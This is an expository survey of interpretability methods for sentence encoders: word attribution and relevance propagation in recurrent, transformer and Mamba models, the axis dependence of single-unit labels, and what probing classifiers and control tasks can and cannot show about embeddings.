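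These networks are extreme, since Hao set most gates almost exactly to 0 or 1, and a trained encoder may never work like the automaton. But users scoring a trained LSTM's words usually don't know how it computes its answer, so they can't tell whether their method suits it. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that such counterexamples will turn up for every method, because any explanation simplifies the model. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task, model or kind of input, instead of whether it is faithful at all. The results for recurrent networks fit that view. Relevance propagation has done well on sentiment, topics and agreement, but its failures are a reason to check it before using it on a new task.

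### Do the rankings still hold?

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern transformers, and the ranking of methods is not consistent across them. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) reran the agreement test with 29,000 natural sentences. A method scored a hit if it ranked the subject among the top two tokens (words or pieces of words). On a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters, the best method was AttnLRP, a variant of relevance propagation, with 88% hits. On the smaller of two GPT-2 models, ALTI-Logit was best with 87%, while AttnLRP reached 71%. The size of the gradient tied for best on the smaller BERT model but was close to chance on Llama 3. The team could not explain why the model families differ so much.

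AttnLRP splits the credit for a product equally between its two factors. The same rule made relevance propagation useless on the review LSTM, so the finding about gates doesn't apply to the products inside a transformer.

The study also found an error in an earlier benchmark, which had counted the first subject in the sentence as the right answer even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's accuracy on GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81, using a measure based on the subject's rank, so an error in the ground truth can evidently affect results as much as the choice of method.

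Other recent work criticizes the deletion tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. Some measure how much the prediction drops when the top words are removed, and others measure how much it drops when only those words remain. Others check whether the scores add up to the output, a test that any method designed to make them add up passes trivially. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), which studies image models, cites earlier experiments in which the ranking of six methods depended on the value that replaced the deleted pixels. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that some tests remove more information for one method than for another, and proposes a correction.

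Planted shortcuts may be a better basis for comparison. Researchers add an artificial word to the training texts of one class, so that the network learns to rely on it, then check whether a method gives that word a high score. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses weaker shortcuts whose effect is known, because earlier studies had covered only extreme cases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) instead uses data in which neither particular words nor positions signal a class. If a method still favours some of them, that preference must come from the method. Both designs would work with a recurrent encoder, and neither assumes that a network must use the subject of the verb.

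### Scores for a decision and scores for an embedding

All the tests of recurrent networks described here concern a single output, such as a topic, a sentiment or whether a verb is singular or plural. They don't measure what a word contributed to the embedding. For example, a word that adds (0.1, 0.2) to the toy embedding changes both coordinates, but it changes the class score by 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0, so a faithful score for the class would be 0.

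The omission score of Kádár and colleagues remains untested. Poerner and colleagues also deleted words, but they measured the change in a class score, not the change in the angle of the whole vector. The weak results for deletion on agreement show that it can miss the word that determines one output, but not how well it measures a word's effect on everything else in the embedding.

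## Do these methods work on encoders of other kinds?

Adi and colleagues objected that studies of hidden units and word contributions "cannot be applied to arbitrary representations". Kádár and colleagues disagree, at least about word contributions. In the published version of their study, they write that the omission score works for any encoder with a fixed-size output, including LSTMs, bidirectional networks, networks that follow a sentence's parse tree, and convolutional networks. The exception is their results on word position, which they think are meaningful only for recurrent networks, because these process words in order and have no fixed window.

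Kádár and colleagues are clearly right that the omission score applies to other kinds of encoder. They computed it for SUM, which only adds up word vectors. The formula also applies to the two encoders that Adi and colleagues mainly compared, an LSTM autoencoder and an average of word vectors. The exception for word position now looks too cautious, because position also made a large difference in transformers when Wu and Albreiki moved segments of a caption around.

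Part of the disagreement is about what "arbitrary" means. The objection holds for both families of methods if an arbitrary representation can be any vector, including one whose encoder is no longer available, but it fails for the omission score if the representation must come from an encoder that one can run. Adi and colleagues' classifier needs only the vectors and the sentences they came from. They call their work complementary to the earlier studies.

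### What each method needs

Some of the methods treat the encoder as a black box, using only the sentences that go in and the vectors that come out. Others need access to the network's inner workings.

| Method | Needs | Use outside gated recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Omission score | The encoder as a black box | Any encoder with a fixed-size output |
| Deleting words to change a decision, LIMSSE | The encoder and a classifier as black boxes | Any encoder |
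| Top-K contexts, mutual information, ranking units by classifier weights | The state at every step | Any network with a vector for each position |
| Ablation | The state at every step, and a way to change it during reading | Any network with a vector for each position |
| Counting the coordinates each word wins | The state at every step | Any encoder with max pooling |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, integrated Jacobians | Gradients | Any differentiable encoder |
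| Relevance propagation | The weights and activations of every layer | Needs a rule for each new operation |
| Cell decomposition, contextual decomposition | The gates and the stored state | Needs a new derivation |

None of these methods works on a stored vector without its encoder. The closest to an exception is how Radford and colleagues found the sentiment unit, from the weights of a classifier. This requires only stored vectors and their labels, but it shows only which coordinate of the output is useful to a classifier. Learning how the unit behaves as the network reads the text, or whether the network uses it, requires running the network.

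Someone who reaches an encoder only through a web service can compute omission scores but cannot compute gradients or look at hidden units. Even with full access, a method may not give useful results. Kádár and colleagues warn that the units of a network that reads backwards may be hard to interpret linguistically. Such a network reaches the object of "dogs chase cats" before the verb, so the words it has already processed come from the end of the sentence. A method that runs on several architectures may also be much less accurate on one of them, as Poerner and colleagues found when they compared LSTMs with convolutional networks.

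### Why single units suit recurrent networks

Labelling single units makes sense if the network treats its coordinates differently from mixtures of them. Gated recurrent networks do this while they read. As in the earlier example of two mixed properties, forget gates can erase one property and keep the other in a single step only if each has its own unit. Of all the possible rotations and reflections of the coordinates, only those that renumber the units or reverse their signs turn every set of gates into another set of gates. The axes therefore matter during reading. (The toy encoder is an exception, since it applies the same z to both units and would work equally well in rotated coordinates. A real GRU has a separate gate for each unit.)

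Once the encoder has finished, the axes may no longer matter. Rotating vectors with a matrix $R$ changes neither their lengths nor the angles between them:

$$(Ra) \cdot (Rb) = a \cdot b.$$

A user who compares embeddings by cosine would get the same results if someone rotated every embedding in the same way. For example, the matrix

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

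rotates vectors clockwise by 45 degrees and turns the toy embedding (0.7, 0.25) into about (0.672, −0.318). The table shows what it does to all the states of the toy sentence.

| Word | Original state | Rotated state |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (0.8, 0) | (0.566, −0.566) |
| chase | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.636, 0.071) |
| cats | (0.7, 0.25) | (0.672, −0.318) |

After the rotation, neither unit fits its old label. The first unit's activation was high at the animals and lower at the verb. It now rises with every word, and someone inspecting it would probably label it a position unit. The second unit represented the verb, and its activation is now positive at the verb and negative at the nouns.

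Rotating the embeddings doesn't change the omission scores, although stretching one coordinate would. Without "dogs", the rotated embedding is (0.530, −0.177), and its cosine with (0.672, −0.318) is still 0.993, so "dogs" still scores 0.007. "Chase" still scores 0.058 and "cats" 0.149. So a search engine that ranks texts by cosine can give the same results with two encoders, even though one has a perfect animal unit and the other has none. A unit label helps explain how a particular network processes text, but on its own it explains little about the similarities users see.

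Max pooling also depends on the axes. In the original coordinates, "dogs" and "chase" each supply one coordinate of the pooled vector. If the encoder pooled the rotated states instead, "cats" would supply the first coordinate, "chase" the second and "dogs" neither, and the result would not be a rotated version of the original embedding. In an encoder with max pooling, a rotation is therefore harmless only if it is applied after pooling.

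### Pairs of words in transformer encoders

The word-deletion method carried over to transformers with little change. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) uses the attention mask to hide one token at a time from BERT, and treats the effect as that token's true importance when judging relevance propagation. The other tokens keep their original positions, whereas deleting a word moves the later words forward. But deletion has difficulty with interchangeable words, and using it as the ground truth brings that problem into the evaluation.

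People mostly use transformer sentence encoders to compare texts, so they often want to know which words made two texts similar. Möller and colleagues split the dot product of two embeddings among pairs of tokens, one from each text. Making the split exact requires fine-tuning, which in their best case lowered the correlation between the encoder's cosine similarities and the correct ratings only slightly, from 0.876 to 0.859.

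Tracing the scores back to the words is harder. The method averages Jacobians over points on a path, and the number of points it needs depends on the layer. When Möller and colleagues stopped at layer nine of the same encoder, 50 points gave a total within about 0.005 of the similarity score. At layer seven they needed 1,000 points to reach an error of about 0.002, and for the layers before that even 2,500 were too few. Another encoder of the same depth did better, with an error of about 0.01 at the input. Their example that links "not" and "good" to "bad" is an attribution to layer nine. By that layer, each position already contains information from the rest of the sentence, so the score for the position of "good" can also reflect other words.

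A few strong pairs may also be misleading. Over 1,000 test examples, the top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the similarity score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. Many contributions, including 38% of those at layer eleven, are negative and cancel positive ones. In one example, "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence and lowered its similarity to the other sentence. A heat map that shows only the strongest pairs would therefore often fail to explain the score. The encoder gave more weight to pairs of nouns and verbs, but an accurate score also depended on most of the other words.

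### Relevance for pairs of words

BiLRP extends relevance propagation to pairs. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced it for images, and Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, applied it to sentence encoders. It runs relevance propagation once for each coordinate $m$ of each embedding. If $r_i^{(m)}$ is the relevance of word $i$ in the first sentence for coordinate $m$, and $r_j'^{(m)}$ the relevance of word $j$ in the second, the score of the pair is

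$$R_{ij} = \sum_m r_i^{(m)}\, r_j'^{(m)}.$$

In the toy sentence "Dogs chase cats", the three words contribute 0.2, 0 and 0.5 to the first coordinate, in that order. In "Cats chase dogs", they contribute 0.05, 0 and 0.8. Only "chase" contributes to the second coordinate, 0.25 in the first sentence and 0.1 in the second. For each pair of words, one from each sentence, we multiply their contributions to each coordinate and add the products. This gives the following scores, with the first sentence in the rows and the second in the columns.

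| | cats | chase | dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 |
| chase | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| cats | 0.025 | 0 | 0.4 |

The scores add up to the dot product, 0.62. Matching words account for only 0.21 of it, about a third, even though the two sentences consist of the same three words.

For a transformer, the method needs rules for operations that the toy encoder lacks. Vasileiou and Eberle treat as constants both the attention weights, which determine how much each position takes from the others, and the number by which a normalisation layer divides its input. They point out that this matches the earlier treatment of LSTM gates. A gate and an attention weight each multiply another value, and that value gets all the credit.

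One test of BiLRP used a BERT encoder fine-tuned to predict the number of nouns two sentences share from the dot product of their embeddings. The correct explanation is known for this task, since only pairs of identical nouns should count. The average cosine between the explanation and this ground truth was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for a method based on plain second derivatives, and 0.67 for a direct comparison of token vectors, which matched identical words of every kind, not only nouns. On new sentences, the encoder's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the true counts, so some of the difference between BiLRP's explanations and the ground truth may come from the encoder rather than the method.

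The second test is especially relevant to sentence embeddings because it measures how well the scores predict changes in the whole vector, whereas the tests on recurrent networks all measured a single output such as a topic. Vasileiou and Eberle built up a sentence from its tokens, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measured at each step how far the partial sentence's embedding was from the full sentence's. The distance shrank fastest with BiLRP's ranking across the models and datasets they tried. Like all such tests, this one relies on inputs that are not normal sentences.

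The scores can also show why an encoder performs badly. One encoder was a BERT model that had not been trained on similarity and took its embedding from a single special position. Its similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with human ratings, compared with 0.85 for the best model. The pairs that contributed most to its similarity scores included nouns paired with the end-of-sentence marker, which has nothing to do with a sentence's meaning.

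Both of these methods work on any differentiable encoder, however it was trained. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* notes that they need two backward passes for every coordinate of the embedding, one per text. With 1,024 coordinates, that is 2,048 passes for one pair of texts, while omission scores for two ten-word sentences take 22 runs of the encoder. The survey concludes that no method is guaranteed to be faithful and recommends treating different methods as independent pieces of evidence. Its example is negation, where several lines of research suggest that similarity models don't take enough account of "not". The advice is sensible, but the two methods for pairs are not very independent, because both multiply one matrix of sensitivities per text. Agreement between them should therefore count for less than agreement between either one and a deletion test.

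### Relevance and influence in state-space models

Most interpretability research now concerns transformers, so researchers have also begun to apply methods developed for transformers to recurrent networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the field back to studies of recurrent networks, such as Elman's and Karpathy's, and lists whether methods transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

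State-space models are the obvious place to try, because they are recurrent. Mamba updates its state and computes its output as

$$h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The three matrices work roughly like the LSTM's gates. $\bar A_t$ determines how much of the old state the model keeps, $\bar B_t$ how much of the input it adds, and $C_t$ what it outputs. They depend on the current input but not on the previous state.

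In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted relevance propagation to this architecture. They started from gradient times input and found three places where the total relevance changes between one layer and the next. One is Mamba's activation function, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18, because the slope also includes the effect of $x$ on $\sigma(x)$. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant restores the correct total. Another is in the recurrence, where the matrices depend on the input. They treat these matrices as constants too. For the explanation, Mamba then becomes a linear recurrent network whose weights differ from word to word.

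The last problem is a gate that multiplies the output of the recurrence. Gradient times input again counts the whole product twice. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues halve the relevance, which in effect gives each factor an equal share. They also tried treating one factor as a constant, but this worked less well. Equal shares had failed on the LSTM for film reviews, yet MambaLRP uses them for the output gate, while assigning no relevance to the matrices of the recurrence. Apparently no single rule is correct for all gates, so each kind of multiplication has to be tested separately.

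The method was tested on Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters that classified film reviews, tweets, medical biographies and pairs of sentences, and it reportedly gave better explanations than gradient methods and attention-based methods. The relevance of the words added up to roughly the class score, apart from what the network's constant terms absorbed. The tests only explained class scores, but the same rules would work for each coordinate of an embedding, so in principle someone could combine them with BiLRP to explain similarities computed by a Mamba sentence encoder.

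Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, compute a word's influence directly from the model's matrices. An input at position $k$ affects the output at a later position $j$ through

$$C_j\, \bar A_j \cdots \bar A_{k+1}\, \bar B_k,$$

and their Influence Score adds up the sizes of these effects over the word's own position and all later ones. This resembles cell decomposition, except that cell decomposition looks only at the final state. Mabrok and Zafari derive their score for networks that average their outputs, so it would suit a sentence encoder with mean pooling better than one that uses the last state.

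Adding up a word's effects on all later outputs favours early words, which have more outputs after them. In the toy encoder, if we treat each state as an output, "dogs" has effects of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, totalling 1.4, while "chase" gets 0.75 and "cats" 0.5. Mabrok and Zafari nevertheless found a strong bias towards recent words in the three Mamba models they studied, so their way of adding up effects can't be the cause. Only one of the models, a version with 2.8 billion parameters and different training data, ranked content words above function words. They present this as a sign that the score captures something that emerges with scale. But a sensible-looking ranking is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, and the score has two known gaps. It treats the matrices as fixed although the words determine them, and it ignores whether effects on different outputs have the same sign.

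### Reading a state that looks like noise

Researchers disagree about whether a state-space model has units worth labelling. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, write that its recurrent structure lacks the explicit neurons of transformers, and they study activation subspaces instead. They selected subspaces whose activity varies strongly with the input and whose removal harms predictions, then multiplied that activity by 2 or 5. This improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. But in the smallest Mamba model they selected 668 of 768 subspaces, and that model's embeddings also have 768 coordinates. The subspaces may therefore be close to single coordinates, and the selection hardly narrows down where the important information is. Mamba's state also has coordinates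 that decay at separate rates, so the argument from gates gives some reason to examine them individually.

Without such coordinate-wise operations, a readable state is unlikely. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) studied how Mamba recalls facts from its input. The model reads pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" and later has to answer "3" when it sees "B". They simplified the model by removing the gates and other non-linear parts and letting the state accumulate without decay. In the ideal solution, the state is a table

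$$H = \sum_n v_n k_n^\top,$$

where $k_n$ is the vector for a key such as "B" and $v_n$ the vector for its value, "3". Multiplying the table by a query $q$ gives

$$Hq = \sum_n v_n\,(k_n \cdot q).$$

If the keys are at right angles to each other and have length 1, every term is zero except the one whose key matches the query, so the result is the correct value.

A full table needs a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. The trained model stores a much smaller table by using shorter vectors for the words. These vectors are only approximately at right angles to each other, so the answers are approximate too. For the model to answer correctly with high probability, the number of entries in the state must grow in proportion to the number of facts, but only logarithmically with the vocabulary size.

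The compressed state looks random, and no entry has an obvious meaning. Koren and colleagues explain that looking for a particular set of weights would be futile, because rotating the output of one weight matrix and undoing the rotation in the next doesn't change what the model does. They therefore looked only at combinations of weights that such rotations leave unchanged. When they used the model's own weights to project the state back onto the vocabulary, the table of facts reappeared, with high values approximately where a key met its value. They used a simplified network and an artificial task for this result. A complete Mamba model's recall followed the same curve after they adjusted one constant, which suggests a similar mechanism but doesn't show that its state can be read in the same way.

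### Concepts in the state of a language model

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, read the states of complete Mamba language models trained on ordinary text. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a state makes the model more likely to produce. They computed the derivative of the model's last layer with respect to the state and averaged it over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J$. To read a state $s$, they computed $Js$ and passed it through the model's own output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary. Rotating the state would also rotate its derivatives and leave $Js$ unchanged, so this method doesn't depend on the axes either.

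They compared the state with the residual stream, the vector at each position that the layers successively add to. One prompt, which never mentions Seattle, was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". In one layer of a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, "Seattle" was the top-ranked word in the state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border", and came back at the last word. But for a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never entered the top 100 in the state, although the model correctly answered with the number 5.

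Wang and Reid measured this more generally using six kinds of task in which the intermediate concept is known. They scored how highly the lens ranked that concept, from 0 to 1. For Mamba-2, the state scored higher than the residual stream on all six.

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
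| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

The sixth task, translation between languages, showed the same pattern. Shuffling the coordinates of the state without adjusting the lens lowered the combined score for two-step questions from 0.679 to 0.431, so the gain from adding the state depends on its content.

The state also retained earlier words. After lists of up to 80 words, about seven of the listed words appeared among the lens's top five in at least one layer of Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, compared with two in the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. The comparison favors the recurrent models because a transformer can also access earlier positions through attention, which the lens does not cover. The counts depend heavily on how many layers are inspected. For Mamba-1, the figure rose from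 0.3 to 7.5 when Wang and Reid included all the layers instead of a small selection. They stress that the counts measure what the lens can recover, not how much the model remembers.

Finding a concept does not show that the model uses it, so they also edited the states. Pushing both the state and the residual stream from one concept towards another brought the new concept into Mamba-2's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. Getting the model to reason with the new concept was much harder. If the edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for a first name, the model should answer "Isaac", but the edited models often just named the new concept. In Mamba-3, editing the state alone led to the right answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the residual stream as well led to it in none.

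## What can a trained classifier read from the final vector?

A probe is a classifier that learns to predict a property of a sentence from its embedding alone. The encoder stays fixed while the probe trains. If the probe does well on new sentences, researchers call the property decodable. For example, the toy encoder turns "dogs chase cats" into (0.7, 0.25) and "cats chase dogs" into (0.85, 0.1). A probe that checks whether the second coordinate is above 0.2 can tell which animal did the chasing. (When "dogs" comes last, its larger z erases more of the verb.)

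### Length, words and order

Adi and colleagues trained probes for three simple properties. They took 200,000 Wikipedia sentences from the encoders' training data, so that the encoders would perform as well as possible, and trained the probes on 150,000 of them.

In the length task, the probe chooses among eight ranges, from 5–8 words to 34–70. Always choosing the most common range gives 20.1% accuracy. In the word-content task, the probe receives the sentence vector and the vector of one word, and predicts whether the word occurs in the sentence. In the word-order task, it receives the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicts which comes first. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on both the word-content and word-order tasks.

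In the word-content task, when the wrong answers were random words, the probes tended to memorise which words were usually right. The researchers therefore took the wrong answers only from words that were right answers for other sentences.

They compared an LSTM autoencoder with a plain average of word vectors, each in five sizes from 100 to 1,000 dimensions. The classifier was a neural network with one hidden layer as wide as its input. The LSTM's accuracy on sentence length hardly changed from 300 dimensions upwards, and with enough dimensions it was between 82% and 87%. On word order, the largest LSTM reached 91%. The averages reached 45% to 65% on length and 70% on order, which is surprising for a method that neither counts words nor tracks their order.

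Averaged word vectors of 100 or 300 dimensions did much better than the LSTM on word content. The LSTM's accuracy peaked at 750 dimensions and fell at 1,000, although its decoder kept getting better at reproducing sentences. Adi and colleagues suggest that the largest decoder had learned so much about language that it needed less information from the encoder. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell for the larger averages, which have no decoder. Perhaps the probes worked less well on larger inputs.

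### How can an average encode length and order?

The norm of a vector is its length as an arrow, and the norm of an average shrinks as the number of words grows. Suppose the word vectors $w_i$ are independent, with a mean of zero and an average squared norm of $v$. For a sentence of $n$ words, the expected squared norm of the average is

$$E\,\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \Big\rVert^2 = \frac{v}{n}.$$

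If a single word vector has a norm of 1, the average of 5 words has a norm of about 0.45, 20 words about 0.22, and 60 words about 0.13, because the words' values partly cancel, and cancel more completely as the number of words grows. Adi and colleagues measured this shrinkage in their averages and think it is one of the main reasons for the result. When they replaced every word with a random one, accuracy on length fell only slightly, so the probe was not mainly relying on words that are typical of long sentences.

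The result on word order has a different cause. Adi and colleagues also trained the probe on the two word vectors alone, without the sentence vector. For the averages, accuracy fell by only about three percentage points, because some words usually come before others in English. The sentence vector may have added those three points by indicating which other words were present, which can make one order more likely. All orderings of the same words have the same average, so an accuracy of 70% is not evidence that the vector encodes order. For the LSTM, accuracy dropped much further without the sentence vector, so its sentence vector does encode order.

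### Shuffled sentences

Adi and colleagues also shuffled the words of every sentence and repeated the three tests without retraining the encoders. The averages' accuracy on order fell to chance, and their other results stayed the same. The LSTM autoencoder's accuracy barely changed on length and content and fell slightly on order. Its decoder became much worse at reproducing the sentences, with its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text, falling from 32.5 to 8.2. Apparently, the encoder can store almost any sequence of words, and most of what the network learned about English is in the decoder, which users discard.

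Skip-thought vectors depended more on normal word order:

| Test | Original sentences | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 82.1% | 68.2% |
| Word content | 79.7% | 76.4% |
| Word order | 81.1% | 76.5% |

Part of the fall in word-order accuracy was expected, since shuffling also removes the regularities that let a probe guess the order of two words from the words alone. This doesn't explain the fall in length accuracy, which suggests that an encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences becomes specialised in normal text. But the skip-thought model also had 4,800 dimensions, a different training corpus and a GRU instead of an LSTM, so the training task may not be the only cause.

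### Syntax and meaning

Length, words and order are surface properties. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) extended the method to ten tasks, with 100,000 training sentences each. They objected that two of Adi and colleagues' tasks give the probe word vectors as well as the sentence vector, which makes it hard to judge the sentence vector by itself. In their own word-content task, the probe receives only the sentence vector and predicts which of 1,000 words the sentence contains.

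The other tasks cover syntax and meaning. Tree depth is the number of levels in the sentence's parse tree, and the researchers chose sentences whose depth was not correlated with their length. The probe also has to classify the tense of the main verb and the number of its subject, and no target word occurs in both the training and the test sentences. In the last two columns of the table, the probe has to detect tampering. The researchers swapped two neighbouring words for one task, and for the other they replaced a noun or verb with one that didn't fit, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy".

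The table gives accuracy in per cent. All the LSTMs read in both directions, use max pooling, and start from the same fixed word vectors, which came from another system.

| Encoder | Length | Word content | Tree depth | Tense | Subject number | Swapped words | Odd word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 20.0 | 0.5 | 17.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of word vectors | 66.6 | 91.6 | 37.1 | 89.1 | 82.1 | 50.8 | 54.2 |
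| LSTM, untrained | 73.3 | 88.8 | 46.2 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 73.3 |
| LSTM, autoencoder | 99.1 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| LSTM, skip-thought | 66.0 | 35.7 | 44.6 | 90.3 | 85.0 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| LSTM, entailment | 71.7 | 87.3 | 41.6 | 86.7 | 80.7 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| LSTM, translation into German | 79.9 | 56.0 | 52.3 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 72.1 | 73.4 |

The average does well on tense because, in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. The probe can therefore usually predict the tense without identifying the main verb. For subject number, the equivalent figure is 75.9%.

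The untrained LSTM's results are harder to explain. Its weights are random, yet it beats the average on every task except word content and does nearly as well as the trained encoders on most. A random recurrent network still mixes each word vector with its predecessors, so its states partly reflect position and context. Conneau and colleagues do not think this explains the result on the odd-word task, where the replaced word can be anywhere, and conclude that other features of the architecture help. Training therefore accounts only for the difference between the trained and untrained rows. For translation, that difference is about six points on tree depth, five on subject number and almost nothing on the odd word.

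Errors in the labels can also inflate a score. An LSTM trained to output parse trees scored 95.1% on subject number, but a linguist who checked 200 of the labels found only 88% correct. The same automatic parser had produced both the labels and the LSTM's training trees, so the LSTM had learned some of the parser's mistakes.

A high score on these probing tasks does not make an embedding generally useful. The entailment encoder was the best for practical tasks such as classifying reviews, but the encoder trained on translation did better on nearly all the probes. Conneau and colleagues compared more than 40 embeddings and found that higher accuracy on word content correlated with better results on every practical task, while higher accuracy on sentence length correlated with worse results on most. They take this as a sign that the practical tasks mainly require knowing which words are present.

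### Does the probe find the property or learn it?

A powerful probe could reach high accuracy by computing the property on its own. If the vector preserved every word of the sentence in some form, a large enough network with enough training data could learn to parse the sentence, and we could infer little from its accuracy about what the encoder had done.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read in both directions. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. No encoder could have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise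 them.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe is no better than the linear one on the real task, but it memorises random tags almost perfectly. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, switches off random units during training. It did not help here, but a much smaller hidden layer did. Adi and colleagues' probes had a wide hidden layer and heavy dropout, so they were the kind that memorises easily.

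Selectivity can also change a comparison between vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower, 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from states that make the word easier to recognise, rather than from a better encoding of parts of speech.

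A high score on the control task depends partly on what the vector encodes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that learned 74.5% of the task's random tags, although it had been the most selective of the probes compared in another test. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random tags. To produce the right tag, the probe first has to recognise the word, which it can do only if the vector reveals which word it is. Low selectivity is best understood as leaving open whether the probe has exploited something irrelevant, as Barez and colleagues describe it in their review.

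The control task also doesn't carry over directly to sentence embeddings, because whole sentences rarely repeat and a probe can't memorise a tag for each. Conneau and colleagues' separation of target words serves a similar purpose. A probe can't succeed on tense by memorising that "walked" is past if "walked" is never a main verb in the test sentences.

### Decodable properties that the task doesn't need

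Even when a probe reads a property reliably and has not simply learned it, the encoder may not have needed that property for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained encoders to judge whether one sentence entails another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They also trained encoders on pairs with only singular subjects and on pairs with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained encoders on equally large samples in which the property varied.

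The table shows probe accuracy for a bidirectional LSTM with mean pooling, where guessing gives 50%. The last two columns are for encoders trained on all the data, starting from either pretrained or random word vectors.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | All data, pretrained word vectors | All data, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 61.4 |
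| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.5 | 67.7 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 72.3 | 63.9 |

Varying the property in training made almost no difference. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, which already encode tense and number. Conneau and colleagues' untrained LSTM also started from pretrained vectors, which is probably why it did so well. Even with random word vectors, the probes stayed above chance. In a further experiment with artificial data, networks encoded a property that was pure noise with respect to their task.

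Ravichander and colleagues selected sentences using a rule for finding the tense that agreed with the original labels in only 89% of cases, so the "constant" data probably still contained some variation. Also, training an encoder on sentences whose tense never varies doesn't push it to remove tense information. The experiment shows that we can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether ordinary encoders use tense, but for these reasons it doesn't show that they ignore it.

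A property in a finished embedding matters only if the next program uses it. A classifier that multiplied the toy embedding by weights of (1, 0) would ignore the second coordinate, although that coordinate reveals which animal did the chasing. Testing whether a program uses a property requires changing that information and checking whether the output changes, as Lakretz and colleagues did with the number units. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) suggests that properties a linear probe can read may be easier for later computation to access and so have more influence on behaviour. That would make a linear probe better evidence of use than a non-linear one, but it is a hypothesis about language models in general and doesn't establish whether a particular property is used.

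### What does a failed probe mean?

Adi and colleagues assumed that if no classifier can learn to predict a property from a vector, the property is not encoded in it, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". That qualification proved necessary. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, the probe for word content was right 88.8% of the time on the untrained LSTM but only 17.5% on the autoencoder. Yet the autoencoder's decoder has to reproduce the sentence from that same vector, so the vector must contain much of the information about the sentence's words. Conneau and colleagues suspect that this information is stored in a form too complex for their probe. A decoder that reconstructs whole texts, as in *Memory Tokens* (2025), can therefore find information that a small classifier misses.

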